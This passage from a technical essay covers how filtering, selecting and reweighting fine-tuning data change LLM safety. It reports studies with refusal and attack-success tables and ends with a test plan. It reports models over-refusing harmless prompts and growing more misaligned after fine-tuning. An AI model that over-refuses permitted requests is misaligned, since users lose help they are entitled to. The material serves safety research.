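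In the weighted data, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values. For the pictures, OpenAI reports only that the fine-tuned model came much closer to the unfiltered one on prompts where the company had found bias. The method does not remove biases that the unfiltered model already had, such as drawing more men than women as chief executives.

### What would carry over to text

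The same steps would work on instruction pairs, with a small classifier that reads a summary of each pair's content. The filter described above would leave 88,200 of 90,000 English pairs and 8,000 of 10,000 Arabic pairs. A classifier that detected only the language would then weight English and Arabic pairs in the ratio 1.02 to 1.25, which would restore the Arabic pairs to their original 10% share.

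Reweighting can't restore the variety that filtering removes. If a filter removes 400 of 1,000 refusals, giving the other 600 a weight of 1.67 restores the total weight of refusals, but not the kinds of request that only the missing 400 covered.

Correcting for a safety filter can also amplify harmful answers that the filter missed, a risk that the cats and dogs example doesn't show. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs about poisons, and the filter removes 80 of them but misses four harmful ones among the 20 it leaves. A classifier that recognises the subject gives each remaining pair a weight of about 5, so the four harmful answers count as much as 20. The correction is strongest where the filter found most of the harm. A developer can limit this by capping the weights and by letting the classifier see only features that the filter should not have affected, such as language, dialect and answer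 length.

### Selecting for quality also changes refusals

Filters unrelated to safety can also change a model's refusals. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (Zeng, Yang and Yang, 2026) studies methods that score pairs during fine-tuning and train only on the most valuable ones. Developers usually judge these methods by how well the model does its tasks after training on less data.

The team started from an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a pool of about 300,000 pairs covering conversation, maths, code, factual questions and safety refusals. Every selection rule got the same number of tokens, and the training recipe stayed fixed. Loss-based selection chose pairs whose answers the model predicted poorly, since those should teach it most. Quality-based selection chose answers that a judge or reward model rated highly, and diversity-based selection spread its choices across subjects.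 These are the results with 10% of the pool's tokens, from runs with three random seeds:

| Selection | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Average answer, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 184 |
| Loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 202 |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 207 |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 189 |
| Attribute-matched | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 190 |

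Models trained on data selected by loss and by quality scored within a point of each other on tasks, but their refusal rates for harmful requests differed by more than eight points. The model trained on loss-selected data refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones, and it was more likely to agree with a user's false statements.

Zeng and colleagues trace these changes to the selected pairs. Long answers were 1.68 times as common in the quality-selected data as in the whole pool, and refusal wording was 1.47 times as common, which is consistent with the model writing more and refusing more. Refusal wording was also 1.25 times as common in the loss-selected data, yet the model trained on that data refused fewer harmful requests. The share of refusals in the data is therefore useful as a warning sign, but it predicts the model's behavior poorly.

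The size of the effects is also somewhat uncertain. The results table shows the variation between seeds for the task score but not for refusals. A combined drift score, whose formula measures change in units of seed variation, never exceeds 0.57. If the formula gives every measure full weight, each measure changed by less than the variation between seeds. The team may have scaled the score differently, but the refusal measurements need to be repeated and their spread reported.

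The attribute-matched row shows the team's own remedy, which starts from a usefulness score such as quality and subtracts a penalty for differences between the selected pairs and the pool in length, refusals, hedging and other attributes. The method kept nearly all of the task gain, with refusal rates close to those of random selection. Balancing subjects alone barely helped, and the answers stayed almost as long as before. A developer who adapts OpenAI's correction to text should therefore include answer length and refusals among the features, as well as subject and language.

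Different goals can require opposite weights. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) gives more weight to pairs the model already fits well, so that the model keeps more of its earlier abilities. A selector that favors high-loss pairs would discard many of them.

### Whether a model needs to see harmful text

Removing harmful text could also leave a model less able to recognise it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The table gives toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

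| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but it also made every treatment work better. Steering, which shifts the model's activations away from toxicity as it generates text, improved the most. With more than 10% 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic again.

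Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than independent directions in its activations, so a rare concept has to share a direction with unrelated ones. Suppressing toxicity then also disturbs those unrelated concepts. More examples give the concept a clearer direction of its own, and simple classifiers trained on the activations did detect toxicity better in the model trained on 4chan data. But the gain after SFT was under two points, so the result offers little support for keeping toxic text when SFT is the only later treatment.

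*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reached the opposite result for knowledge. It filtered medical text from pretraining data as a safe stand-in for dangerous subjects. One version kept the medical tokens in the model's input but gave them zero weight in the loss. Another replaced them with a placeholder. The researchers then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused new medical questions about twice as often as a model trained on unfiltered data, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. Zero weight gave slightly fewer refusals than no filtering. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

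Both results can be right because the models face different tasks. Recognising toxicity means judging how somebody uses words, since the words in an insult also occur in harmless sentences and a model can't avoid learning them. A model without medical training only has to notice that a question contains unfamiliar material. The token-filtering paper gives this explanation and some evidence for it. Its filtered models could still tell medical text from other text but were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease.

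That weakness matters for borderline pairs. A model that has barely learned chemistry could refuse every question about dangerous chemicals, but it would struggle to answer the question about bleach and ammonia while refusing one about making a poison. The refusal test didn't cover this, because every medical question in it called for a refusal. Filtering out a subject suits a developer who wants the model to avoid all of it, but not one who wants the model to answer some of its questions well, because that requires knowing the subject.

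### Rewriting and tagging harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept harmful subjects in the data but changed how the text presented them. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). A language model rewrote text scored 1 to 3 to explain the subject responsibly. For example, it turned a web page about postcards of lynchings into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. Text scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons, and essays on why such acts are harmful.

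The team also inserted a special marker at random places in the unsafe text, making up 5% of its length. After training, a high probability of the marker suggests that the text is unsafe. During generation, the software compares several continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the marker, and chooses the most probable of the rest.

Each 1.7-billion-parameter model then went through instruction tuning with safety data, followed by fine-tuning on school maths. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this fine-tuning.

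| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| Full method, including the marker | 8.4% |

Training only on the safest text made the model five points less safe than training on everything. Maini and colleagues conclude that the model had never learned how to respond to harmful material. The later steps show the effect of exposure to such material less clearly, because they also added text written by a model that already had safety training. Some of the improvement may come from imitating that model's responses.

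Before the maths training, attack success was near zero for all the models, so a test straight after instruction tuning would have missed the difference. The evidence on over-refusal is less clear. The paper's main test found no increase in refusals of harmless prompts, but its introduction mentions a modest one.

All of this evidence comes from pretraining and only partly carries over to SFT. A model that reaches SFT has usually read a great deal of harmful text already, so deleting a few thousand harmful pairs hardly reduces its exposure. It may still lack examples of good responses. The closest SFT equivalent to Maini and colleagues' rewriting is to keep the request, replace the answer, and train on the new pair at full weight.

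Perfectly clean data wouldn't guarantee a safe model either. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on sets in which a filter had found nothing unsafe, and they still produced unsafe images, apparently by combining harmless elements. Fine-tuning them on safe images then increased the rate of unsafe images. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports similar behaviour in language models trained on a synthetic medical world. The models reasoned from safe text to unsafe conclusions.

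### Whether weights still matter after long training

The effect of weighting can also fade as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs in small photos and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, this effect had disappeared for most of the weights.

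This is because the network could fit every training example. The gradient from a positively weighted pair shrinks as the model learns its answer, however large the weight, so the weight affects how soon the model learns the pair but not whether it does. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) worked out the theory behind this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) show that in a simplified network, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its effective weight.

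Weights can lose their effect as training continues, but when Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class instead of lowering its weight, the network kept favouring the other class to the end. Penalising large parameters also preserved some of the effect of weights. The standard SFT loss belongs to a family of losses whose gradient on an example never quite reaches zero, and according to *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), the effect of weights had so far been seen to fade only with losses in that family.

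Instruction tuning usually stops long before this point. Developers make one to three passes over the data, while a language model in Byrd and Lipton's tests took over 100 passes to settle under the more extreme weights. Some training pairs also conflict. If the model can't distinguish a safety question from a request for a weapon, it can't assign a probability of 1 to both answering the first and refusing the second, so the weights still determine the balance between answering and refusing, however long training lasts.

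Recent pretraining work shows that weights can matter a great deal in language models. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on seven parts general knowledge to one part maths. Doubling the weight on maths, with the same text in the same proportions, raised the model's score on grade-school maths from 27.67 to 38.59 and its general knowledge score from 31.40 to 32.27. Each figure comes from a single run.

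The safety risk comes from small positive weights on harmful pairs, because their effect adds up over repeated passes. While the model has barely begun to learn an answer, 60 passes with a weight of 0.05 have about the same effect as three passes with a weight of 1. A developer who increases the number of passes should therefore test the weights again. A weight of zero avoids this problem. A negative weight pushes the model away from the answer, and because that push is unbounded, it can destabilise the model.

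### A test plan

These side effects are hard to predict, but a developer can measure them on a small model before training a large one. The plan compares five training runs with the untouched starting model:

| Model | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no fine-tuning | Shows whether any of the runs reduced safety |
| All pairs, equal weights | Gives the result without any treatment |
| Random removal | Shows the effect of having less data |
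| Filtered | Shows what the filter adds to random removal |
| Reweighted | Shows whether weights do better than deletion |
| Reweighted, with the weights shuffled among pairs | Shows the effect of unequal weights that carry no information |

The comparison should include the starting model because fine-tuning on filtered data can still damage a model, as Dolly did in Zhang and colleagues' test. The damage also depended on the model. Fine-tuning on unfiltered Alpaca pairs caused no obvious drop in safety for Llama 3 but a severe one for Qwen2.5, so developers should test on a model from the family they plan to release.

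Removing training data at random can reduce misalignment or increase it. It reduced misalignment in Rosser and Lee's test with bad financial advice, but *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) found that it increased misalignment when the data were ordinary conversations that had passed moderation. On Petri, an automated audit developed at Anthropic, GPT-4.1's misalignment score rose by 0.13 after training on all the data, by 0.21 after training on a random half, and by 0.12 after training on data filtered with a classifier. The filter looks very useful compared with random removal but hardly helped compared with no filtering, so a developer needs both comparisons.

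The runs should differ only in how the data is treated. Zeng and colleagues match the number of tokens rather than pairs, because a filter may remove mostly long answers. They also keep the training settings and test prompts the same, and use the same random seeds for each method. The reweighted runs need the same average weight as the unfiltered run, so that the effect of smaller training steps isn't mistaken for a safety gain.

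Each model then gets four kinds of test:

- **Harmful compliance.** Use plain harmful requests and requests with attacks, then fine-tune each model briefly on harmless data and test again. In *Safety Pretraining*, the differences appeared only after that step.
- **Over-refusal.** Include harmless prompts from every subject the filter touched. López-Ávila and colleagues' 18 types of harmless prompt are a good checklist. They include satire, historical discussion, and terms from other cultures that sound dangerous out of context.
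- **General ability.** Test knowledge, maths, code and instruction following, and record the average length of answers.
- **Languages and groups.** Repeat the harmful and harmless prompts in each language and dialect the model serves, and swap the names of groups in otherwise identical prompts.

Small test sets can hide effects of the size seen here. If two models each refuse about 10% of 200 harmless prompts, the 95% margin on the difference between them is roughly six percentage points, which is larger than the rise from 9.6% to 14.4% under quality-based selection. With 1,000 prompts, the margin falls to 2.6 points. Each language needs its own 1,000 prompts, because an average over all languages could mask a large decline in Arabic. Repeating each run with three random seeds shows whether a difference persists across seeds.

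Some checks don't require training a model. The developer can count the pairs in each language, subject and answer type before and after filtering, as OpenAI did with captions, and add up the weights in each group. If a filter has removed a fifth of the Arabic pairs, the developer will see it within minutes.

It helps to decide beforehand which results would settle the choice. If the filtered model is safer than the model trained with random removal but refuses more harmless questions, the developer can restore borderline pairs on the affected subjects and retest. Reweighting is worth its extra complexity only if it beats both the filtered run and the run with shuffled weights.
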